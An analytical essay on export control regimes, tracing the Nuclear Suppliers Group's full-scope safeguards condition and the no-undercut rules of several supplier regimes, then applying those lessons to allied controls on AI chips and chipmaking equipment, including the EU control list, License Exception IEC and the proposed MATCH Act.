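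South Korea's order for a French reprocessing plant collapsed more easily, and Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, suggests why. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, told the Americans that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales. When South Korea's ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material, a US official pointed out that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Canada meanwhile made its reactor sale conditional on South Korea's joining the NPT, which South Korea did in April 1975. The treaty requires full-scope IAEA safeguards, so Canada obtained from South Korea the condition it could not get the London group to adopt for all customers.

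### The dormant years

The full group of suppliers met in September 1977 and did not meet again until 1991, though its guidelines stayed in force. The Carter administration had lobbied for the full-scope condition, and France responded by talking of withdrawal and arguing that the group had achieved its aims. The United States then put its hopes in an international study of nuclear fuel cycles. Joseph Nye, the American official responsible, later told Stewart that this had sidelined the question.

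Pakistan was by then building centrifuges to enrich uranium, largely from parts that were not on the trigger list. They included inverters, which regulate the electricity supply to motors and have many ordinary industrial uses. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for them. Because there was no functioning group of suppliers, Britain drew up lists of countries in 1978 and approached them individually, first five that it believed made inverters and then six more that might. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year.

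Stewart thinks that regular meetings would probably have helped suppliers coordinate controls on such goods, even without agreement on the full-scope condition. That seems right, but his own evidence suggests that governments might have avoided the forum even if it had been open. Britain was wary of approaching the Soviet Union about Pakistan because it feared that Moscow would exploit the matter, and France preferred informal contacts to formal approaches through the group.

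### One condition for every buyer

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 brought the suppliers back together, and by then France was preparing to join the NPT. Participants at a meeting that October were told that Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had all adopted the full-scope condition as national policy, according to a summary of British records, *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023). The United States and Germany already had it. In Warsaw on 3 April 1992, 27 governments made it common policy; the text is in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). At the same meeting, they agreed on controls for dual-use goods, including denial notices.

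According to *Pages 10-11 from FCO 177-779* (2023), Germany preferred to put the decision in a separate statement rather than change the guidelines immediately, so as not to deter new suppliers. The Group did not publish the condition as part of the guidelines until 1995.

Before 1992, a country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor while running an uninspected plant elsewhere, secretly or openly. A supplier that required inspections at all of the country's nuclear plants risked losing the order to one that required them only at the reactor. From 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to refuse the order unless the country accepted full-scope IAEA safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material. Suppliers could still compete on price, credit and engineering, but not by requiring less inspection. The group's public statement from Warsaw stresses the need to keep commercial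 competition from compromising members' shared aims (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992).

A uniform condition is also easier to check. A member can tell whether a rival's sale breaks the rule by finding out whether the buyer has the required agreement with the IAEA, without seeing the contract. Most buyers took on no new obligation, since countries that had joined the NPT without nuclear weapons already had to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards. The condition mainly restricted sales to the few countries that had stayed outside the treaty, notably India, Pakistan and Israel. According to the Group's account in the 2026 IAEA document, almost all licence refusals by members have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards.

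Two exceptions remained. Members could supply items essential to the safe operation of an existing plant if the plant was under IAEA safeguards, and they could honour existing agreements. British officials expected governments to bring old contracts into line as soon as possible. But by 1994 members were questioning whether Russia was keeping its commitments, because it was supplying India with enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant.

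### The exception for India

Under the NPT, only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, so the guidelines treat India as a state without such weapons, although it has them. India would not open its military programme to inspectors, so it could not meet the full-scope condition. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation, which required an exception from the Group.

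The negotiations took three years. A meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement, and New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, described the discussions as "robust" in a statement carried by Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members met again in September and adopted an American draft by consensus. But WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which opposed the decision, said that six governments had objected openly and that the United States had pressed them hard.

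The Nuclear Suppliers Group statement sets aside the full-scope condition for India and lets members sell it trigger-list items for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. In effect, it restored the 1978 standard for one buyer. India pledged to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, maintain its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the Group's guidelines. Members must report their approved sales to each other. But the text does not directly address what would happen if India tested again, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted. Imported fuel could also free more of India's own uranium for weapons.

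It is debatable whether the exception violated the NPT, as WILPF claimed. The suppliers had argued for years over whether to demand full-scope IAEA safeguards, which would have made little sense if the treaty had plainly settled the matter for its parties. The decision is better evidence of how consensus works under pressure. Any member could have blocked the change, so a strict rule should have been hard to loosen. But the most powerful member wanted to loosen it, and smaller governments had to consider how a veto would harm their other interests.

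The United States nevertheless spent three years seeking permission that no court could have forced it to get. Going ahead alone would have encouraged other suppliers to make exceptions for their own favoured buyers. The statement instead relaxed the standard for India and let every member sell there on the same terms, so American firms gained no exclusive right to the market.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

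By the time China joined the Group in 2004, it had built one power reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and agreed to supply a second. It later supplied two more there and two larger ones near Karachi. Like India, Pakistan has nuclear weapons and has not accepted full-scope IAEA safeguards, but the Group has not granted it an exception. China argues that agreements made before 2004 cover the later sales.

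The guidelines give China's position some support. For countries that joined after April 1992, the 2016 IAEA text applies the full-scope condition only to agreements "drawn up after their date of adherence". The exemption covers little beyond Chashma's second reactor if "agreements" means contracts for particular reactors, but if the word includes a general promise of nuclear cooperation, China can keep supplying reactors under that promise indefinitely. The United States took the narrower view and objected that the third and fourth reactors at Chashma went beyond what China had disclosed when it joined.

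The Group has no court to rule on the dispute, and tightening the clause would require China's consent. The text still requires suppliers to put exempt sales under IAEA safeguards and to "strive for" the full-scope condition as early as possible, but it sets no deadline. The exception for India probably also made it harder for other members to object.

The other members could detect China's reactor projects in time, since a power reactor takes years to build and China did not hide the work. Late detection, which makes cheating attractive in the simple model of undercutting, was therefore not the problem. The members lacked an agreed reading of the rule and a punishment they were willing to impose. The United States had changed the rule with everyone's consent, whereas China relied on its own interpretation of an exemption, which is quicker and needs no votes.

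### What made the conditions checkable

Suppliers can at least see most of the trade that the trigger list covers. Reactors are enormous, few countries can build them, and their specially designed parts have little other use. In 1974 Kissinger needed only six other governments in the talks. Most of today's 48 members lack a complete fuel cycle and are major importers, so far fewer than 48 could undercut the others on a reactor sale. The conditions worked much less well on the inverters Pakistan bought, because many firms made them and they looked like ordinary industrial goods.

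A nuclear sale also leaves the buyer needing fuel, spare parts and technical help for decades, and the supplier can withhold them if the buyer breaks its promises. Even France depended on American enriched uranium, and US officials saw this as leverage when they were trying to bring France into the group. But a supplier can overuse this power. According to the Wilson Center, Brazil turned to West Germany partly because it had come to see the United States as an unreliable source of fuel and wanted to be able to enrich its own uranium.

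Finally, the IAEA does the inspecting, so suppliers don't have to. It applies the same kind of agreement whoever sold the plant, so a buyer can't get gentler inspections by changing supplier. If the agency's board finds a serious violation, the Group's members are supposed to meet within a month to compare their national policies and decide on a response. The system still depends on inspectors knowing where to look. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted full-scope IAEA safeguards, yet it ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. From 1997 the IAEA strengthened its inspections to make such programmes harder to hide.

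## Rules against approving what a partner has refused

Common conditions of supply, such as the full-scope IAEA safeguards in the nuclear trade, set out what suppliers should demand of every buyer. They don't settle what happens when one government refuses a licence because it distrusts a particular buyer, and the buyer then takes the same order to a supplier in another country. Most supplier regimes have a no-undercut rule for this, under which the second government promises to consult the first before approving the sale.

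### From refusal to consultation

Suppose Alder's government refuses to let the pesticide company have its vessel because the company shares an address with a firm that once bought ingredients for nerve agent. The government sends a denial notice to the other members of its regime. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) list what such a notice should contain for the more sensitive goods: the item's number on the control list, the quantity, the stated use, the reason for the refusal, and the names and addresses of the consignee (the firm that receives the goods), any agents and the end user.

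Two months later the company orders a similar vessel from Birch, and Birch applies for a licence. Officials there search the notices on file, find the refusal and contact Alder's government, which can explain its suspicions more fully than it may have wanted to in a notice to some 40 governments. Birch's officials may also have information to share, perhaps that they visited the plant last year and found it making pesticide. Birch's government can still approve the sale, because the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) leave each licensing decision to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the government concerned. But consultation makes undercutting riskier, because Birch's government couldn't claim that nobody had warned it if the vessel later turned up in a weapons plant.

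These rules work only if officials recognise that a new order matches one a partner has refused. The Australia Group requires consultation only when the exports are "essentially identical". For a chemical or biological agent, that means the same substance, and for equipment it means items with "the same or similar specifications and performance being sold to the same consignee". The word "similar" gives officials some room to match orders for slightly different equipment, but the consignee must be the same.

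The Group's policy also does not cover refusals under catch-all controls. If Alder's government had blocked the export of an unlisted vessel, Birch's government would not have to consult Alder's, and might never learn of the order, because Birch would normally need no licence. The Group does encourage members to share information about catch-all refusals.

### Five versions of the rule

The Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime each have a formal no-undercut policy, according to *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study by the US Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Wassenaar Arrangement and the European Union have their own versions.

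| Agreement | What members notify | How long a denial counts | Must a member consult before approving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Denials of listed items; catch-all denials are voluntary | Until it expires or the denying government withdraws it | Yes, except after a catch-all denial |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, Part 2 (dual-use goods) | Denials of listed items; catch-all denials are voluntary | The guidelines set no period | Yes, according to GAO |
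| Missile Technology Control Regime | Denials of listed items | The public guidelines set no period | Yes, according to GAO |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Denials of listed items to non-members; for sensitive items, also approvals that undercut a denial | Three years | No, but it must report the approval, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 |
| EU dual-use regulation | Denials of listed and unlisted items | Until the denying state withdraws it, with a review within three years | Yes |

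The promise to consult is hard to find in some of the published rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-related Dual-use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2016) tell members to consider whether the end user has been turned down before, but ask only that members consult each other "as necessary and appropriate". The firmer commitment that GAO describes presumably comes from less public arrangements among the members.

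The Wassenaar Arrangement has the weakest version of this rule. Under its rules, one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member can approve the sale first and report it later. It has to report the sale only if the goods are on the Sensitive or Very Sensitive Lists, which in 2002 held about 24% of the dual-use items. The time limits for reporting have not changed since the founding text of 1996. CoCom did have a no-undercut rule, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out.

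In the simple model of undercutting, learning of an approval within 60 days would count as quick detection. But detection deters only if punishment follows, and Wassenaar prescribes no penalty. The goods may also have shipped by the time its members learn of the approval.

Only the EU's version has the force of law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), a member state must check the others' refusals before it grants a licence, and consult any state that has refused an essentially identical transaction. The definition of "essentially identical" is wider than the Australia Group's, because the two transactions can share either the consignee or the end user. The duty also covers unlisted goods that a government has stopped under a catch-all control. A state that approves the sale anyway must explain its decision to the other members and the European Commission.

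### What the auditors found

GAO counted 951 denial notices across the four regimes, 66% of them from three countries. The United States sent a large share, but GAO withheld the names of the other countries because they were classified.

In each regime, between 45% and 65% of the members had never reported a refusal. Some may have had none to report because they receive few applications for dangerous goods. Several governments, including those of Australia, France and Japan, also informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences that would probably be refused. An informal warning may stop the sale, but the other members receive no refusal notice, so they don't learn that the buyer is looking for a supplier.

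Between 1996 and 2001, the United States itself failed to tell the Australia Group that it had refused 27 licences for exports to countries such as China, India and Syria. Fifteen of them involved chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents. The State Department said the government had refused the licences for reasons other than concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but the Group's secretariat thought members should report every refusal of a listed item, whatever the reason. The department's documents also showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the cases for these concerns, and the department could not explain why it had not reported those.

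Many notices also arrived late. The chair of one regime told GAO that even a month's delay would give a country more than enough time to shop around. Wassenaar was the only regime with deadlines, and its members met them about 36% of the time between 1997 and 2001. Its secretariat objected that any analysis would be flawed until staff had entered all the notices in a new database. American notices were delayed partly because the government waited to send them until an exporter had finished or given up an appeal.

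Notices could take days or weeks to get from the regime to its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's electronic system took two days on average, while the Australia Group distributed paper copies weekly and the missile regime monthly. When GAO asked to see past notices, State Department staff retrieved the electronic ones in minutes and took six months to produce the paper ones. A licensing officer would have had little chance of finding a match in those paper files before deciding on an application.

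A bigger problem was that three of the regimes collected reports of refusals but not of approvals, even though approvals are what undercut a partner. If Birch's government skipped the consultation and licensed the vessel, Alder's government might find out only through its intelligence services or by luck. Members that consult are therefore easier to observe than members that break the rule and stay silent. A member that breaks the rule can even use a denial notice to find a buyer whose order nobody has filled.

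Wassenaar did collect approvals of sensitive goods, but only as half-yearly totals, which US officials considered not detailed enough to match against refusals. Earlier in 2002, GAO had found that the approval reports for some chipmaking equipment left out what the machines could do and what the buyer wanted them for. That May, the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group report their approvals too, but members worried about disclosing commercial secrets. One State Department official thought such reports unnecessary because the regimes were "self-policing" and relied on trust. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann 2019) still named Wassenaar as the only regime whose members shared information on the licences they granted.

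GAO's figures therefore don't show how often members undercut each other or how often consultation stopped a sale. Diplomatic protests provide some indirect evidence. From 1998 to 2002, the United States sent at least 34 protests to 11 other members, questioning whether their planned exports fitted their commitments. The State Department could not say in each case whether the export had gone ahead.

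At a special meeting in December 2000, 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members declared that Russia's shipment of fuel to the Tarapur nuclear power station in India would be inconsistent with its commitments. Russia delivered the fuel the next month. The dispute concerned the full-scope condition rather than an earlier refusal, but members who object in a consultation under the no-undercut rule have no more power than that meeting had.

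### When the second supplier asks for no licence

A no-undercut rule also depends on both governments requiring a licence, and GAO describes a case from the computer trade in which not all did. Wassenaar members had agreed to control computers above 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, an older measure of computing power). The United States kept that threshold in its rules but let some more powerful machines be exported without a licence. In January 2002 it announced that computers for countries such as China, India and Russia would need a licence only above 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000.

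Several members accused the United States of acting alone. In September Wassenaar raised the common limit to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the US Commerce Department. Until then, an American firm could have sold China a computer of 150,000 MTOPS without applying for approval, even if another member had refused to sell one. A duty to consult before approving exports would not have prevented this, because there would have been no application to approve.

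Similar gaps open when members adopt list changes at different speeds. Wassenaar members agreed on a set of changes in December 2000. The EU put them into its rules within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt all of them.

### Figures since 2002

There has been some institutional progress since GAO's study, mostly in the EU, but the regimes themselves have changed less. The Australia Group has had no major reform in ten years, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), even though it is the only regime without Russia, which had resisted fuller denial notices in the others.

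EU governments refused 813 licences in 2022, for goods worth €0.98 billion, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). They authorised exports worth €57.3 billion that year. In 2024, they authorised exports worth €77.6 billion, according to the Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), and blocked 487 transactions worth €200 million, according to Mulassano (2026). The value of refusals thus fell from about 1.7% of authorised exports to 0.3%. A few large orders can dominate such totals, so governments didn't necessarily become more lenient.

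Refusals are much more common for some goods than for others. In 2022 EU governments refused 37 exports of cyber-surveillance equipment and approved 224, so they refused about one in seven. Denial notices are likely to be more useful for goods like these than for machine tools, where most buyers are harmless.

The Commission and the member states share refusals through an electronic system, which gained a function for reviewing old ones in January 2022. That year officials finished reviewing the refusals from 2013 and were partway through those from 2014, so a refusal can apparently stay on file for most of a decade. British authorities licensing exports from Northern Ireland can use a separate secure tool to look up EU refusals and consult the state that refused. The EU has therefore opened part of its system to a government outside the union, though under a special legal arrangement for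 one territory. As with GAO's count, the number of refusals doesn't show how often a second government received the same order or what it decided.

### Advance notice in export credits

Governments also undercut each other when they lend to foreign buyers. A state agency may finance a power station abroad so that a domestic firm wins the order, and a rival government may respond with a cheaper or longer loan. Since 1978 a group of mostly rich countries has limited this competition through the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, an informal agreement under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods, and normally requires the buyer to pay at least 15% of the contract up front. A member must notify the others before committing to certain terms outside the usual ones, and they may match its offer.

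Suppose the usual limit on a loan is ten years and Birch's government wants to offer twelve. It notifies Alder's government, which then offers twelve years as well. Birch's government is now lending for two years longer and has gained no advantage. If the others can match the offer before the buyer signs, k in the simple model (the number of rounds before they find out) is zero, and even a very impatient government has nothing to gain. Members may also match loans from governments outside the Arrangement, such as China's, so an outside supplier doesn't automatically win.

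Matching would work badly for safeguards. If Birch's government dropped its inspections and Alder's government did the same, neither firm would have an advantage, but the buyer would get an uninspected vessel whichever firm won. A cheap loan mainly costs the treasury that grants it, whereas a missing safeguard can endanger people in other countries. Supplier regimes could still copy only the advance notice. If Wassenaar members had to report an undercutting approval ten days before granting it, instead of up to 60 days afterwards, the government that had refused could object before the goods shipped.

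### Ten thousand accelerators

Now suppose that Alder's and Birch's countries also make AI chips. Larch, a cloud company, orders 10,000 chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, from a firm in Alder's country. Alder's government refuses to approve the export because it suspects that Larch rents computing power to a foreign army. Six weeks later, Larch's subsidiary, Larch South, orders 10,000 chips, each with a TPP of 7,500, from a firm in Birch's country.

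The chemical, nuclear and missile regimes would not require a consultation, because an ordinary AI accelerator is not on their lists. Wassenaar's rule would apply only if its Sensitive List covered the chip. Even then, Alder's government would have up to 60 days to report its refusal, so Birch's government might decide before the notice arrived. It could also approve the sale after reading the notice and then take up to 60 days to report the approval, by which time Larch South could have the chips running. If Larch South is in a Wassenaar country, Birch's government would not have to report the sale at all, because the exchange covers only exports to non-members.

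Alder's government might instead have acted under a purely national control, as the United States often does with chips for China. Wassenaar would then require no notice, and the firm in Birch's country might not need a licence.

If both countries were in the EU, Birch's officials would have to decide whether the transactions were essentially identical. A difference of about 6% in TPP probably wouldn't matter much, though the chips might also differ in memory or in how fast they exchange data. The change of buyer is harder to judge. Larch South is a new consignee, but if Larch itself will use the chips, the end user is the same and Birch's government must consult. If Larch South says it will serve its own customers, officials have to decide whether to believe it.

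A chip agreement that borrowed the Australia Group's wording would let this order through without consultation, because Larch South is not the same consignee. Governments could close that gap by treating every company that Larch owns or controls as the same consignee. They would then need reliable ownership records, and Larch could still ask a friendly company to place the order.

How the rule compares goods also needs to change, because computing power adds up across chips. Larch South could instead order 20,000 chips with a TPP of 4,000. Each has half the performance of the chip that Alder's government refused, so officials could reasonably say that it isn't similar. But the total TPP is 80 million, the same as the original order. The larger group of chips would lose some speed passing data between chips, though probably not enough to reassure Alder's government. A rule for AI chips would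 therefore have to compare whole orders, and add up smaller orders that Larch's companies place in several countries.

A more powerful chip could also escape the rule. If Birch's country offered a new chip with a TPP of 16,000, that chip's performance would hardly be "the same or similar", although Alder's government would have even more reason to object. The agreement would have to treat a refusal as covering any chip at least as powerful as the one refused.

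Larch could also use the accelerators remotely. If a data centre operator in Birch's country bought the 10,000 accelerators and rented Larch access to them, the operator would need no export licence, so Birch's officials would have no application to compare with the denial notice.

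## How chip-supplying governments align their controls

A promise to consult before approving an export that a partner has refused does little if the two governments control different AI chips. The obvious place to agree on a common list of chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which already covers semiconductors and whose members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The arrangement has not produced such a list for advanced AI chips, so governments have looked for substitutes.

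### Wassenaar's difficulties with chips

Talks on a successor to CoCom began in November 1993, during an effort to ease Russia's access to high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia joined the successor, Wassenaar, which decides by consensus, so Russia can now block controls on goods its own army wants to buy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes to the export control regimes' lists in 2024 to Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine.

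Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on less contentious goods. At their December 2025 plenary, they updated the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, and dropped some underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no change for advanced chips. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

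Wassenaar would be slow even without Russia, because its members hold one regular plenary a year and then need months to write the changes into national law. A threshold based on computing power would still catch each new generation of chips, but a yearly meeting is a poor way to keep up with sellers who redesign their products around the details of a rule. Nvidia's A800 and H800 kept roughly the computing power of the chips they replaced but escaped the US limits of the time because Nvidia had slowed the links between chips.

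A common list would also leave the main disagreement, over China, unresolved. Wassenaar is not aimed at any country, so two members could list the same chip, and one could refuse every Chinese order while the other approved them all, without either breaking a rule. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is also not a member.

### The substitutes

Unlike the supplier regimes, several of the substitutes bind companies rather than the governments that license them.

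| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU control list | Exporters and licensing authorities in 27 countries | Licences for listed chips and equipment | National penalties for firms; EU legal action against governments |
| US rules on foreign-made goods | Firms anywhere that use certain US technology | A US licence | Fines, prosecution or loss of access to US goods |
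| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Dutch and Japanese exporters | Licences for listed chipmaking machines | National penalties for firms; no published penalty between governments |
| US License Exception IEC | No foreign government, since joining is optional | Controls equivalent to the US ones | Exporters have to apply for US licences |
| MATCH Act (a bill) | Foreign equipment makers, if their governments do not align | Restrictions comparable to US ones | US controls on the foreign equipment |
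| US–Malaysia trade agreement (not in force) | Malaysia | Alignment with US controls and no backfilling | Tariffs or termination |
| San Francisco Declaration | Nobody legally | Cooperation and working groups | None |

### The EU's way round the veto

EU law lets the Commission add items to the common list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted, chiefly in the export control regimes. Russia's veto in Wassenaar could therefore have kept new items off the EU's list too. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar had not added the items those commitments covered. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) treats both these commitments and the regimes' decisions as a basis for updating the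 list.

The first update to use this device, in 2025, covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. The second took effect on 20 November 2026 and added some less powerful chips designed for data centres, according to The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). These need a licence if their TPP is at least 1,600 and their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic circuits. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 600 square millimetres of such circuits has a density of 6.7, so it needs a licence. With 800 square millimetres, its density would be 5.0 and it would not need one. The second update could therefore cover the weaker chips that Larch, the imaginary cloud company, might order in greater numbers after a refusal, but only if their performance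 density is high enough.

The US chip rules of October 2023 used the same density figure but set their main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 and 1,000 square millimetres of circuits meets that threshold but neither of the two on the EU's list. Governments can therefore leave room for undercutting even when they use the same measures.

In the EU, advanced chips are now on a common control list, and member states must by law consult before approving a chip export that another member state has refused. But European companies design few AI chips, so this matters most for chips that pass through Europe and for chipmaking equipment, which the new list also covers more fully. The member states accepted the latest commitments in April 2026 and the controls took effect seven months later, which is quick by the standards of the regimes.

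### How far American law reaches

The United States can also control foreign goods without asking another government. A foreign-made product may need a US licence if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, often 25%. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts can also need a licence if its maker relied on certain US technology or used equipment derived from it. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in China.

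The United States applied the rule to Huawei in 2020 and to advanced AI chips more broadly in October 2022. If Alder's country were the United States and Birch's firm needed Alder's machines to make its vessels, Birch could no longer undercut Alder without a licence from Alder's government. In the simple model of undercutting, n, the number of governments that can grant a licence, falls towards one.

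The reach has limits, however. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against wider use of these powers, recounts how an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML was bound for a Chinese customer during President Trump's first term. Its American content was below the threshold, so Washington could not block the shipment directly. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The Dutch licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. Diplomacy worked in this case, but it depended on the Dutch government's willingness to cooperate.

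Each extension of the rule also gives foreign firms another reason to stop using American parts in their products and gives their governments a grievance. In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy many machines from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023, but nobody published its terms. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and Dutch controls took effect in September. Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch controls covered equipment including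 some immersion lithography machines, which print patterns with deep ultraviolet light and can make fairly advanced chips without the newest lithography technique.

These controls legally bind Dutch and Japanese exporters. The two governments' obligations to the United States are much less clear, because no public text states them. The controls also left Chinese buyers nine to eleven months to place orders after the American rules came out.

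The largest remaining difference is over servicing machines already in China. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese chip factories, but the Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even at factories known to produce advanced chips. Chipmakers rely on the supplier's engineers to keep machines running, so a refusal to service them would hurt quickly. In the nuclear trade, suppliers kept leverage after delivery because buyers long depended on them for fuel and parts. Servicing offers similar leverage over chipmakers, which the Netherlands and Japan have so far chosen not to use.

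Aligning its controls has nevertheless given the Netherlands more authority over some of ASML's exports. In September 2024 ASML announced that it would need licences from the Dutch government, rather than the American one, to export two of its older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, because the Netherlands had updated its own controls. Amuse on X cites this as evidence that negotiation works.

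### An exemption for governments that match

The same month, the United States made this kind of exchange a general rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department's export control office, imposed worldwide licence requirements on certain quantum computers, chipmaking tools and related know-how that the multilateral regimes had not yet agreed to control. It also created License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls) for countries that adopt equivalent controls on the same items.

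Suppose a firm in Texas wants to ship a listed etching machine to Italy. The firm can ship without applying for a licence because officials have found that the technical parameters in Italy's rule for that machine substantially match those in the American rule. If Italy had no such rule, the firm would have to apply. This exception to the licence requirement works item by item, so a country can qualify for one machine and not for another.

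The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows how governments responded at first. Nine countries, including the United States, were eligible for at least one item when the rule began on 6 September 2024, and fifteen were eligible by 2 December. The Netherlands was among those added. Japan qualified for several kinds of equipment but not for the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. The table did not include South Korea or Taiwan, and it did not cover AI accelerators.

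It's hard to say how much of this the exception caused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), says that several partners had already announced or adopted similar controls. The penalty for staying out is also mild. Applications for exports to a group of trusted countries have a presumption of approval, so if a government does nothing, its importers mainly face some paperwork and delay.

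The exception has a deeper weakness as a remedy for undercutting, because it compares the lists' technical parameters and not the licensing decisions officials make. Birch's government could control the same machine as Alder's, earn the exemption, and then license the machine to a buyer that Alder's government had refused. The exception doesn't require it to consult Alder's government first. Still, the approach gives governments a reason to adopt the same list. It doesn't require Russia's consent, and officials can extend it to new items without renegotiating a treaty.

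### The MATCH Act

Many members of Congress think the allies have had enough time to align their export controls with those of the United States. In April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would set a deadline for doing so.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two kinds of restriction in the bill. The first bans exports of certain essential machines to anyone in China. An amendment removed one type of etching tool from this ban but kept immersion lithography. The second names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and covers their factories and affiliates, so a new subsidiary would not need to be listed separately. Restrictions on these sites also cover spare parts and servicing.

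American negotiators would first ask the allies to adopt comparable rules. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version gives them 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90. If diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to control the foreign equipment itself. According to Amuse on X, the House version expressly bars officials from using its waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice. The bill's standard is therefore closer to a test of results than that of License Exception IEC, which depends on the wording of a list.

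The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill in April by 36 votes to 8. By July, supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures on China, and Beijing criticised the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees called on Congress to pass it as part of the defence bill, and an aide to Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor in the Senate, expected it to be included. It had not become law by early December.

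The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO, quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls are effective and there is no leakage. That may be true of smuggling, but American critics mostly object to sales and servicing that Dutch law permits.

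Money also explains the opposition. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, and its German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf would share any losses. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued that the restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines. This is plausible in the long run, but China already has strong reasons to develop its own equipment. Because China is trying to replace ASML's machines anyway, ASML may have less future business there to protect than it claims.

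The MATCH Act would make the threat to punish uncooperative allies more credible, because it would leave the executive less room to overlook a refusal. The United States has leverage over ASML because the company depends on American components and software. But the allies could respond by doing only the minimum the law requires and sharing less intelligence about suspicious buyers. Kissinger secured French participation in the Nuclear Suppliers Group by promising that it would make decisions by consensus. The MATCH Act takes nearly the opposite approach, perhaps because the United States needed France's signature in 1975 but can now restrict some of the chipmaking machines directly.

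### Malaysia's promise not to backfill

Malaysia packages chips and hosts a growing number of data centres, but it has no company like ASML to protect and does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. On 26 October 2025 it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. Most of the agreement covers tariffs, farm goods and investment, but Article 5.2 covers export controls and goes further than anything the multilateral export-control regimes ask of their members.

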